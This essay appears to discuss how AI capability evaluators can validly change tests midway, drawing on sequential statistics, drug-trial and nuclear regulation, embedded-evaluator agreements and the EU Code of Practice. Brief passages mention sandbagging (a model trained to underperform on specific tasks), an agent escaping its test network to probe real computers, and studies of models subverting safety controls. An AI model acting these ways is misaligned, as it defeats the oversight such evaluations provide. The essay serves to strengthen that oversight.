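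The evaluator may pause, extend the test or change the bet before any task, using everything learned so far. If the model seems very weak, the evaluator could bet on a rate of 5% instead of 10%, with multipliers of 0.25 and 1.1875. The average multiplier for a model at the threshold is still 1. The evaluator cannot choose the multipliers after seeing whether the model solved the task, or replace the task with one that a dangerous model would have less than a 20% chance of solving.

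E-values also permit the extension that the conditional error principle ruled out. If the evaluator had used them from the start, 15 successes in 100 tasks would leave their product at about 0.7, and the evaluator could validly run another 50 tasks. To pass at the end of those 50, the model could solve at most 3 of them.

The same interim result shows how the methods differ. Suppose again that the model has solved 7 of the first 50 tasks and the evaluator decides to run 80 more:

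| Method, chosen before testing | Most successes in the 80 new tasks that still give a pass |
|---|---|
| E-value | 8, or a product of 20 at any earlier point |
| Fisher's combination rule | 9 |
| Inverse normal rule, equal weights | 10 |
| Conditional error of the original 100-task plan | 11 |

The e-value is the strictest method because it also covers every other moment when the evaluator might have stopped. Another method is probably better for an evaluator who expects at most one change, but an evaluator with an uncertain deadline has more reason to accept the e-value's strictness.

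### Sequential tests of language models

Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to language models, mostly to save computation. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) considers systems that keep producing answers until a checking program approves one. It proves that releasing an answer as soon as a p-value drops below a nominal limit does not give the promised safety, and calls this the sequential equivalent of p-hacking. It instead uses an e-process, a running e-value like the one above.

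Some of the clearest results concern a model that answers the same question repeatedly and goes with its most common answer. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses e-processes to decide when further attempts are unnecessary. Across five models and four benchmarks, the actual error rate stayed below the nominal level, and the method matched or beat several alternatives with substantially fewer attempts on average. The answers it certified early were right 94.5% of the time. A classical sequential test also worked well in practice, but its mathematical guarantee does not apply to this problem. More attempts were needed when the leading answer was harder to separate from the others. Similarly, in the example above, a model with a true rate of 12% would need, on average, nearly four times as many tasks as one with a rate of 5%.

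Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, come closer to a capability evaluation by estimating a new model's average score on a fixed set of questions without asking all of them. For every possible average, they keep a running product of e-values and discard the average once the product reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error rate. The remaining averages form a confidence sequence, a range that stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen beforehand. A safety evaluator could stop testing once every score left in the range was below 20%.

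Hsu and Shekhar also use earlier models' answers to predict which questions will be most informative. Poor predictions slow the method down but do not make it invalid. In their experiments, choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes did better than more elaborate strategies, so an evaluator with a small team may lose little by keeping the selection simple. *CELEUS* (2026) also selects informative samples, for evaluations where a human or an AI judge must give each verdict. It computes its predictions before the evaluation and keeps them fixed.

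The choice of null hypothesis matters when evaluators use these methods. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) presents a test for whether a failure mode exists, which lets an auditor search for failures with any sampling and stopping scheme. If the null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists, an auditor who finds none has not shown with 95% confidence that the system is safe.

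*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach. The evaluator starts with a probability distribution for the model's ability and updates it with each result. The updated distribution does not depend on why the evaluator stopped, so repeated looks at the results need no correction. However, this does not guarantee a 5% error rate. If an evaluator keeps testing a model exactly at the 20% threshold until the updated probability of "below 20%" reaches 95%, it eventually will. A Bayesian stopping rule can still be useful for deciding how precise an estimate needs to be, but an evaluator who has promised a limit on false safety conclusions must check that the rule stays within it.

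### Reusing the same test data

All the methods described so far need new tasks after a change, and evaluators run short of new tasks over a long programme. Dwork and colleagues' *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a safer way to reuse old ones, called the reusable holdout. Analysts work freely on one set of data but can access a second, the holdout, only through a computer program.

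In one version, the program compares an average on the open data with the same average on the holdout. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised tolerance, it returns the open-data figure, which tells the analyst almost nothing new about the holdout. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one unit from a limited budget. For example, if a prompt solved 31% of 2,000 tuning tasks and 30% of 2,000 hidden tasks, the program would return 31%. If another prompt solved 38% and 30%, the program would return a figure near 30%, and the evaluator would learn that the prompt suited the tuning tasks but not the wider class.

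The budget depends on the size of the holdout. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of misleading hypotheses the holdout can handle grows only with the square of the number of items. It proposes a different mechanism that gives only yes-or-no answers, which reveal less than scores. For a suite of 100 expensive hacking tasks, neither mechanism is likely to remove the need to write new tasks, since chance alone moves a score by about 4 points and the added noise would increase that variation. Both suit large question sets better. They protect only against what the evaluators learn, so they cannot help if the tasks have leaked into a model's training data.

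### What drug regulators ask of adaptive trials

Drug regulators have had to decide which of these methods they will accept as evidence. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the drug industry agree common guidelines, endorsed a draft guideline on adaptive trials in June 2025. The US regulator, the FDA, published it that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). As of December 2026, it still appears to be a draft. The FDA's page marks it as not for implementation, and reports of the ICH's 2026 meetings list other guidelines as newly adopted. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* lists one on clinical practice, and RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* lists one on stability testing.

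E20 defines an adaptive design as one with changes planned before the trial begins and based on the trial's accumulating data. This definition excludes unplanned changes, such as an amendment that a monitoring committee proposes after a surprising interim result, and changes based entirely on information from outside the trial. So even if the conditional error principle makes an unplanned change statistically valid, E20 offers no assurance that a regulator would accept it.

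For planned changes, the trial's sponsor has to justify the adaptive design and keep the adaptations few and simple. The plan must state the timing of the interim analyses, what may change, the expected rule for changing it and the methods of analysis. Those methods must control false positive findings and give estimates with little or no bias. E20 warns that changing the sample size in response to the estimated effect can more than double the false positive rate if the final analysis ignores the change.

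E20 generally prefers methods that remain valid if the sponsor departs from the expected rule, because an interim analysis may reveal something the rule did not cover, such as an unexpected side effect. For the same reason, it recommends futility limits that a sponsor can override without raising the error rate, unlike the one in *C-REGS 2*. If simulations are needed to establish the error rate, it suggests that 100,000 or more runs per scenario may be important.

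Much of the E20 guideline concerns who may see the interim results. An independent committee should review them and recommend changes, and an outside statistical group should prepare them. The sponsor should usually be able to carry out a recommendation without seeing the data behind it. The change itself can also reveal a result if a formula sets the new sample size from the interim effect, because anyone who knows the formula can work out the effect from the new size. E20 therefore suggests offering only a few possible sizes. An AI developer could likewise work out interim results from the number of extra tasks, and might then press for a different setup.

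Drug companies have objected that justifying an adaptive design seems to take more effort than justifying an ordinary one, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*. In AI evaluation, the extra effort seems reasonable when a change could clear a model, but less so for a simple planned interim check that can only stop the test early if the model has already failed.

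### Where the guarantees stop

Every calculation above controls the error rate for testing one fixed claim, namely that the model's success rate on a certain class of tasks, with a certain setup and scoring method, is below 20%. If a change alters that claim, the error rate no longer applies to what the evaluator wants to know.

A new scorer can do this without anyone noticing. Let *R* be the model's true success rate, *d* the share of real successes that an AI judge detects, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The rate the judge reports is then

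*d* × *R* + *f* × (1 − *R*).

A judge that detects 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures reports a 22% success rate for a model at the 20% threshold. One that detects 60% and wrongly flags 1% reports 12.8%. If the evaluator switches to the second judge and keeps the cut-off of 13 out of 100, a model at the threshold passes about 60% of the time. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether the true failure rate exceeds the limit, using a cut-off adjusted for the judge's errors. This adjustment requires good estimates of those errors, usually from answers that people have marked, and the errors may differ on the next model.

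New tasks or prompts raise a similar problem. *The statistical analysis of a clinical trial* uses Fisher's rule to combine the p-values from before and after a trial changes which patients it admits. Rejecting the combined null hypothesis does not show in which group the treatment worked. In AI safety, this could let a dangerous model pass. A model that solves 2 of 50 old tasks has a *p*₁ of 0.0013, which is already below the threshold of 0.0087, so it would pass even if it then solved all 50 new and more realistic tasks. The result would still be valid, because Fisher's rule only tests whether the model's success rate is below 20% on at least one of the two sets.

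When evaluators find a better prompt halfway through, the safest course is therefore to set aside the first half's results and test the model with the new prompt on new tasks, using the full 5% significance level. With 50 tasks left, the cut-off is 5. Bridging runs can show how the old and new scores relate, but the two halves still can't be treated as one sample.

Finally, the methods assume that the tasks are a random sample from some defined population. *Knowing When to Stop* states this assumption, along with two others: that the tasks come in random order and that the model's behaviour stays the same throughout. It warns that selecting items adaptively can break the random-sample assumption. Hsu and Shekhar can select adaptively because their claim concerns only the average over a fixed list of questions, and their calculation corrects for how likely each question was to be chosen. Many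 safety suites are neither a random sample nor a complete list, because experts write the tasks they can think of and have time to build. No formula can extend a success rate on those tasks to "hacking tasks" in general.

Related tasks within a single suite can also make the test unreliable. Suppose the 100 tasks consist of 20 groups of five near-copies, and the model solves either all or none of each group. A model at the threshold would then solve 13 or fewer tasks about 21% of the time, because the suite effectively contains only 20 independent tasks. The e-value also becomes unreliable. Five matching failures multiply the product by 1.8, and the average multiplier per group is 1.45 when it should be at most 1. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether models can read financial charts, handles related items by placing one bet on each independent block. An evaluator can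 do the same with each group of tasks, but has to group them before seeing which ones the model solves.

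## Who should be consulted before a change, and what should they decide?

Statistical methods can limit the errors that come from acting on interim results, but they cannot show that a new scorer or set of tasks still measures the right thing. Someone has to judge that, and readers have more reason to accept the judgement if someone other than the evaluator examined the change before it took effect. How much more reason they have depends on what that person could do about the change, since "consultation" can mean anything from receiving an email to holding a veto.

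### Four powers that share a name

Suppose an evaluator wants to replace its human markers with an AI judge halfway through a programme, and consults an outside reviewer.

If the reviewer only has the right to be told about a change, the evaluator sends a dated notice and goes ahead. The notice makes it hard to hide or backdate the change, but it doesn't stop the evaluator from making a bad change. The notice is more useful if the reviewer may publish it.

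A reviewer whose role is only to advise might say that the AI judge overlooks partial solutions, but the evaluator can ignore this. Outsiders therefore learn more from seeing the advice and the response than from knowing only that the evaluator consulted someone. In May 2026, METR published its review of part of an Anthropic risk report, together with an updated review that accounted for Anthropic's planned revisions. Both documents list the differences between the two versions, and METR promised to publish another review if Anthropic's final text changed METR's opinion.

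A reviewer who agrees to the change accepts the AI judge as a fair way to score the test. The agreement also binds the reviewer, who cannot later reject the judge because of an unwelcome score. The evaluator may still make the change without the reviewer's agreement, but then cannot claim that the reviewer accepted it.

Letting a reviewer veto a change gives readers the most assurance, provided the reviewer is independent. A developer with a veto could block every change that might make its own model look more dangerous.

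### Agreement before a drug trial

The FDA's special protocol assessment is based on the third of these powers. A drug company submits the plan for a major trial and asks whether particular features, such as the number of patients, the main outcome and the analysis, would be adequate to support approval. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days, and asks companies to apply at least 90 days before the trial starts. The two sides put any agreement in writing. A company without an agreement may still run the trial, unless the FDA stops it under its separate powers to protect patients.

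The agreement covers only the trial's design. The FDA does not promise to approve the drug, because approval depends on the results. Once the trial has begun, US law allows changes to the agreement only if both sides consent in writing, or if the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug decides that a substantial scientific issue, essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness, has been discovered since testing began.

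The FDA used the second route in 2013 against Amarin, the maker of a fish-oil drug called Vascepa. The two had agreed on a trial to show that Vascepa lowered triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, in patients already taking statins. The trial succeeded, but by then large trials of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides in such patients prevented heart attacks, so the FDA withdrew its agreement. Amarin appealed and lost. A later trial that counted heart attacks, strokes and similar events directly found about 25% fewer of them with Vascepa. This result doesn't make the FDA's decision wrong, since the first trial could not have shown this benefit.

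An AI oversight body could be in the same position. It might agree to a hacking test and then learn from real attacks, while testing is under way, that models with low scores can do serious damage. It would need a way out of the agreement, but a narrow one. The agreement would be worth very little if either side could withdraw just because it disliked the result.

### Which changes need permission?

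Few programmes could wait 45 days for a reply about every bug fix. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long faced this problem with power plants, whose operators make many small changes each year. Its rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets operators approve most of these themselves. The starting point is the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and calculates what would happen in various accidents. An operator needs the NRC's approval if a change alters the plant's technical specifications, which are operating limits attached to its licence, or if it would do any of the following:

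- make an accident covered by the analysis more than minimally more frequent, or its consequences more than minimally worse;
- make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely, or its consequences more than minimally worse;
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material;
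- depart from a method of evaluation used in the safety analysis.

Operators first screen out changes that don't affect anything the analysis relies on. For the rest, they answer these questions in writing, keep the answers and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. The NRC can therefore refuse the more serious changes and is only told about the others.

The last item on the list is the closest to AI evaluation because it concerns how the operator assesses safety rather than the plant itself. An operator may adjust part of an accepted method without permission if the results are essentially the same or conservative, meaning they show a smaller safety margin. It may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the intended use.

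Lowering the cut-off from 13 to 12 in the earlier 100-task test would give a model at the threshold a 2.5% chance of passing instead of 4.7%, so the evaluator could make that change alone. Raising the cut-off to 14 would make the test easier to pass, so that change would need approval. A new prompt could raise or lower the score, so the evaluator would have to compare the old and new prompts on the same models to find out whether the change needed approval.

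An evaluator could adapt the nuclear questions into a short screen, and send a change to an outside reviewer if the answer to any of these is yes:

1. Could the change make it easier for a model to pass?
2. Does it alter the threshold, the decision rule or the class of tasks that the conclusion covers?
3. Does it bring in a scorer or analysis that no reviewer has accepted for this purpose?
4. Has anyone who proposed or shaped the change seen results that it would affect?
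5. Would the answer to any of these questions be yes for all the changes since the last review taken together?

The weakness of this arrangement is that the party wanting the change also answers the questions. In 2010 and 2011, the San Onofre plant in California installed new steam generators, and its operator concluded under 50.59 that their design did not need the NRC's prior approval. A tube leaked in January 2012, inspectors found unexpected wear in many others, and the plant never reopened. The NRC's inspector general reported in 2014 that agency inspectors had missed weaknesses in the operator's evaluation when they examined it in 2009. An approval process might not have caught the design fault either, but an outside reviewer of AI tests should still regularly check a sample of the changes that an evaluator decided not to submit.

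### Journals that accept a study before it has results

Registered reports apply the same idea to scientific publishing. Researchers send a journal their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting data. Reviewers can ask for changes while they are still easy to make, and if the reviewers are satisfied, the editor agrees in principle to publish the study whatever the results. After the results come in, the reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and that the conclusions follow from the data. They may not reject the paper because the results are dull or inconvenient.

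Researchers who need to depart from the plan have to ask the editor first. The editor can accept a small change, such as a replacement for broken equipment, if the paper reports it. The editor may send a larger change back to the reviewers, and can withdraw the promise to publish if the study is no longer the one they assessed. The researchers can still continue the study without that promise.

In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of this gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they are less sure about. But unless psychologists almost never test a wrong idea, selective reporting must be part of the reason the 96% figure is so high.

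A government institute could make an AI evaluator a promise like the editor's. It would review the test plan and commit in advance to treating the result as evidence, whatever it showed, as long as the evaluator sought consent for later changes. This would give the evaluator a reason to ask before changing the plan, which a duty only to notify does not.

### Why trials hide their own results

The procedures above assume that whoever decides on a change has not seen the results it would affect. In a long drug trial, somebody has to look at the results early, because patients may be coming to harm. Trials therefore give this job to an independent data monitoring committee of the kind the E20 draft guideline describes, usually made up of a few doctors and a statistician. The committee meets the company in an open session to discuss matters such as recruitment and missing data, and compares the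 treatment groups in a closed session afterwards. It then normally tells the company only whether it recommends continuing, stopping or modifying the trial.

The arrangement also leaves the company free to change the design. Suppose that midway through a heart trial, outside research suggests the main outcome should include strokes. A company that hasn't seen its own results can add strokes without suspicion. The committee should generally not propose the addition itself, because it knows whether the stroke results favour the drug. The FDA's 2006 guidance on these committees warns that a sponsor who sees interim comparisons may no longer be able to make even justified changes without bias.

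A trial of the weight-loss drug Contrave shows what can go wrong when interim results get out. The trial compared the drug with a placebo to check that it did not damage the heart. A quarter of the way through, 35 patients on the drug had had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, against 59 on the placebo, and in 2015 the manufacturer made this apparent benefit public. By the halfway point the totals were 90 and 102, so between the two analyses the drug group had 55 of these events and the placebo group 43. The trial's leaders stopped it early after the disclosure, so it did not establish whether the drug was safe for the heart.

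### Can an AI evaluator build the same wall?

A programme can partly separate decisions about changes from knowledge of the results. One group would run the model and see its outputs, while a second would decide on changes without seeing the scores. The first group could still report broken tools, crashes and costs to the second. This would prevent an evaluator from checking transcripts for signs of cheating only after an uncomfortably high score.

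Scorers can also be consulted without knowing which model a change would benefit. Suppose an evaluator wants to refine its marking scheme and gives the scorer 400 transcripts, 100 from each of four models, with the models' names removed. The scorer can identify ambiguous cases and propose a rule for them. The evaluator has to withhold the totals, because if the scorer counts 88 successes and published results show that the three older models had 66 between them, the scorer can work out that the new model had 22. Models also have recognisable writing styles, so removing their names may not hide them from an experienced scorer.

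The results of an AI evaluation are harder to conceal than those of a drug trial because a single result is more informative. A doctor can't tell from one patient's recovery whether the drug was responsible, but an engineer who watches a model take over a simulated company network knows exactly what happened and may tell colleagues. Many evaluators are also too small to keep two groups apart, especially during a four-day test. People who work on elicitation have to see what the model does, so they need separate tuning tasks.

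The developer is the biggest weakness in any attempt to keep results from those consulted about a change. It usually hosts the model, so its staff may be able to read every prompt and answer in their logs unless the contract forbids it. A developer who is consulted after seeing the results is in the position of a drug company that has seen interim data from its own trial. Technical protection is possible in principle, for example through secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer where two parties can work without exposing their secrets to each other. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) discuss these in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, but caution that such tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

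Charnock and colleagues also recommend separation of duties, but to stop evaluators leaking the developer's secrets. METR does this at Anthropic. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team inside the company is doing. This does not separate the people who see a model's results from those who can change the test, although the same habits and systems could do that too.

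### Advice without control: the AI Airlock

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has tried a lighter form of consultation. Its AI Airlock is a "regulatory sandbox", a controlled setting in which companies and the regulator explore how existing rules apply to new products. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and took seven products from 51 applications. Three went through testing in several environments, and the other four went through only simulation workshops with experts.

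According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the regulator helped to shape the initial hypotheses, refine the regulatory questions and choose suitable ways of testing. The companies then did all the testing and analysis themselves. Their reports are not MHRA policy, so the regulator can still reach a different view of the products later, and its advice is not an endorsement of the companies' figures.

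The recorded changes concern the questions and the test conditions more than the scoring. Six of the seven case reports have a section on how the regulatory question was refined, and it comes before the hypotheses, when a change could not yet favour a result. The most instructive change in conditions was the planned move of TORTUS, a tool that listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes, from tests in a virtual environment to running on data from real consultations.

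The company tested two safeguards. One removes invented content from the notes. It cut the share of text that strayed outside the product's intended purpose from 2.2% to 0.3% in the virtual tests, and from 2.9% to 1.3% in real use. The other blocks attempts to manipulate the model through a free-text box. It worked well in the virtual tests, which included many deliberate attacks, but had no significant effect in real use, because doctors hardly ever attacked the system. Had the company stopped after the virtual tests, it would have overestimated how much both safeguards improved everyday notes. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities should be careful in applying this lesson, because their tests may be specifically about a few determined attackers, even if such attackers are rare among ordinary users.

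The Airlock also supports asking the fifth question in the screen above. Workshop participants considered Numan's weight-management product. Features that seemed low-risk individually, such as long-term memory and personal advice, together made it look more like a medical device than a wellness app. The MHRA concluded that periodically reviewing how features interact is more reliable than reviewing each addition.

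The companies lacked a rule for deciding which changes were significant. The MHRA found the existing guidance dated, fragmented and hard to apply consistently to software, so manufacturers depend on case-by-case discussions with the bodies that certify devices. An independent evaluation of the Airlock found that participants were very satisfied with the process but that their most consistent request was for clearer regulatory guidance, which suggests that good advice did not make up for the missing rule.

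### What the 2026 evaluator agreements allow

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. That September, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was receiving access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions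 in narrow categories, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, for instance, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as outside assessors. Their terms differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes placing six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

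Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the fullest terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will examine OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. They will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI approves the staff and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control and will give an unredacted version of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes to that committee.

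None of the terms described in these announcements amounts to a change rule. The closest is in OpenAI's arrangement with METR, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run. Within the agreed run, access and safety arrangements, it sets its own priorities and may "iterate on searches, analyses, and elicitation experiments". This protects METR's independence because it doesn't need OpenAI's permission to try a better method. But the arrangement doesn't provide for anyone outside to learn whether METR changed a search before or after seeing the first results.

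Transluce's agreement comes closer to prior consultation, but only on access, not method. Its staff can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides. In practice, this gives OpenAI some power over methods too. If Transluce realised in the third week that it needed training data to test a claim properly, OpenAI could rule out that test by refusing. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, so any refusal will at least be open to public criticism.

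Critics have concentrated on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve each member of an assessment team and choose which staff they speak to, and argues that this falls short of the employee-like access its chief executive had promised. The criticism of access is fair, but an evaluator with full access could still change its test after seeing the results, and it would have more results to see.

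Two published proposals could help close this gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating concerns. The quarterly reports would be a natural place to list changes of method. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around the developer's stated safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. Fixing the claim in advance makes a later change of method easier to judge, because a reviewer can check whether the new method still tests the same claim.

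### Dividing the powers

The developer, the independent reviewer and the government body have different knowledge and interests, so they should not have the same power over a change. One workable division of power is as follows.

| Kind of change | Developer | Independent reviewer | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot make it easier to pass | Told, without task details | Told, and checks a sample | Told in a periodic summary |
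| Could make it easier to pass | Advises on facts | Can refuse | Told before the change takes effect |
| Alters the threshold or the claim | Advises | Can refuse | Agrees, or publishes its objection |

The developer never has the power to refuse a change to an outside evaluator's test. It can still decline to cooperate, and rules about who decides cannot prevent that. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and argued that only legal mandates for outside evaluation would change this. If the threshold belongs to the developer's own policy, its board may also have to approve a change, and some laws require notice to a regulator, but neither step replaces a reviewer who can refuse the change.

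### What consultation costs

Consulting the developer about a test can reveal its contents. If a developer learns a month before release that an evaluator will add tasks on attacking power stations, it could train its model to do badly on such tasks while leaving the underlying skills in place. The evaluator can reduce this risk by not describing the tasks and asking only factual questions, such as whether the hosting system cuts off long answers or whether this is the version that will go on sale. Only the developer may know the answers, and the test could be useless without them. If the developer has to see more, the evaluator can wait until the developer has finalised the version for release and lodged a hash of the model's files, which would expose any later training. The developer could still add filters outside the model.

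Consulting a regulator about a change may compromise its later judgement. If its staff have approved a new scorer, they will be reluctant to conclude that it was useless, and the developer will remind them that they approved it. The special protocol assessment partly solves this problem. The regulator agrees to the design but not to the conclusion, and keeps a narrow right to withdraw its agreement if the science changes. It can also have different staff advise on the design and judge the results, and publish its advice so that outsiders can see what it committed to. A small institute may not have enough specialists to separate these roles, in which case it would do better to be notified of changes and leave the power to refuse them to someone else.

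The most practical objection is lack of time. Most outside evaluations of AI models take less than the FDA's 45 days. Dave Kasten of the evaluator Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is too little time for any reviewer to consider a redesign properly.

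Most of the consultation can happen earlier, however. A reviewer who approved a change rule months before only needs to confirm that the trigger occurred each time the rule is used. The screening questions deal with many of the remaining changes. For the few left, the evaluator and reviewer can agree on a deadline of, say, two working days, and on what happens if the reviewer misses it. A missed deadline could count as consent if the change cannot help the model pass, and as refusal otherwise.

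Some changes cannot wait even two days. Other fields let people make such changes first and review them afterwards. A US nuclear plant may depart from its licence conditions if this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no permitted action would obviously suffice. A licensed senior operator must approve the step first, and the plant must notify the NRC, within an hour if the step departs from its technical specifications. Doctors running a drug trial can change the protocol at once to remove an immediate hazard to patients, provided they then inform the FDA and the ethics board.

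Suppose an AI agent in a hacking test finds a way out of its simulated network and starts to probe a real company's computers. The evaluator should cut the connection immediately, even though this changes the agent's tools for the rest of the test. A senior staff member who is not running the test could authorise the disconnection, record the time and the scores so far, and tell the reviewer the same day. The reviewer would later decide whether the results from before and after can be combined, and until then the evaluator would not report that the model is below the threshold. An approaching release date would not qualify as an emergency, because the developer can move it.

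## What do laws and official codes require when methods change?

Evaluators and developers can adopt consultation procedures like these voluntarily, but the laws and official codes on advanced AI require much less. Most of them concern the developer's framework, the document that sets its thresholds and describes how it will assess models and respond to the results. A developer that changes its framework usually has to disclose the change and give reasons, but can do so afterwards. None of the laws or codes below requires a developer to consult an outsider before changing a test.

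| Instrument | What triggers a duty | Who must be told, and when | Reasons owed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, framework | Any update | The EU's AI Office, within five business days after the company approves it | How and why it changed | None in the Code, but fines under the AI Act |
| EU Code, report on a model | Grounds to doubt the case for the model's safety | The AI Office, on the same timetable | How and why it changed, with a new safety justification | As above |
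| European Commission's own tests | Nothing specific to method | Nobody | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | A "material modification" of the framework | The public, within 30 days | A justification | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | The same | The same | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| White House Accord | Nothing specific to method | Nobody | None | None |

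### The EU Code: tell the regulator after deciding

The fullest rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which covers the models that could do the most widespread harm. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company may instead show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act, the law behind the Code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these companies, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

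A signatory's framework must describe how the company will update it. Under Measure 1.3, each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. Under Measure 1.4, the company must show the unredacted update to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of the update being "confirmed". An update is confirmed once it has received the approvals that the company's own procedures require. A company that raises a threshold therefore need not tell the AI Office until it has made the decision, and the Code does not require it to wait for a reply before applying the new threshold.

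The company must also reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. The reassessment must list any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them, much like a list of deviations in a research paper. METR (2025) outlines a framework designed to meet the Code, with separate headings for what triggers a reassessment, what it contains and the changelog.

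### When a better test casts doubt on an old result

The Code's rules on Model Reports come closer to regulating tests. A company must normally give the AI Office this report by the time it puts a model on the market. In the report, the company must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe how it ran and scored its evaluations, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one. The report must contain all results relevant to understanding the risks. So if a company scored the same outputs in two ways and the model was below its threshold under only one, the company would struggle to defend leaving out the other result.

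Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. Examples include a serious incident, new tools for the model and a material improvement in evaluation methods. Suppose a company had cleared a model using AISI's original token limit for hacking tasks. AISI's finding that models could do far more with a higher limit would give the company grounds to repeat its full risk assessment, even though the model had not changed.

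The company then has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update. But if it deliberately changes a model that is on the market, it must complete the new assessment and report before releasing the changed version. The Code does not require this work in advance when only the test changes.

It also requires less when a change makes a model look safer. A new scorer that halves a model's score does not undermine the case for safety, so it triggers no special update. The AI Office might first learn of it in the next regular report, which is due at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions. The screening questions suggested earlier would do almost the reverse and send such a change to a reviewer first.

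The Code partly covers conclusions that depend on earlier ones. A company can skip some duties, including outside testing, for a model that is at least as safe as an already assessed "safe reference model". The reference model loses that status if a better test later shows that its risks may be unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference model or carry out the duties it had skipped. That is a long time to leave a model on the market after the basis for its exemption from those duties has failed.

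### Standards that force tests to change

Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to be accurate in the test setting, informative about the real world and reproducible. Elicitation must be at least "state of the art" and at least match what relevant attackers could achieve. These standards rise as methods improve, so a company that keeps an old test for consistency may eventually breach them.

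The appendix and its definitions do not include pre-specification among the many good practices they list, such as adequate sample sizes, statistical power, keeping test data out of training and hiding information that could bias human markers. A company could try several scorers, choose one after seeing the results and still satisfy most of the list. Requiring it to disclose all relevant results reduces the problem, but the AI Office would still have to work out which scorer the company had intended to use.

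The company must keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations for at least ten years after release, and keep track of key decisions in its risk assessment in case the AI Office asks. These records could include the date it chose the scorer, though the Code does not specifically require this.

Two other provisions support the safeguards above. Evaluation teams must have enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that could make a model seem less capable than it is. A company may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of an outside evaluator's tests without the evaluator's express permission, which makes it harder for the company to follow the results and then press for a change of method that suits it.

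### When the Commission runs the test

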